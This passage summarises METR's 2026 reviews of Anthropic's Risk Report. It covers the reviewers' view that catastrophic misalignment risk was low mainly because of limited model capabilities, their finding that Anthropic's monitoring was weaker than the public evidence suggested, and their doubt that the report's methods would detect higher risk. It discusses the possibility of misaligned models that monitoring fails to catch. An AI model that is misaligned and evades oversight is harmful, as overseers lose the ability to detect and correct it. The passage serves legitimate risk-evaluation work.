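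In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This argument needs no failure rate, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe will not cause one however often it misbehaves. But a more capable model can invalidate this argument more quickly than the other two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*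 (2026), published in November, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A low estimate from such methods is weak evidence of safety, because the methods might have produced the same estimate for a more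 dangerous model.
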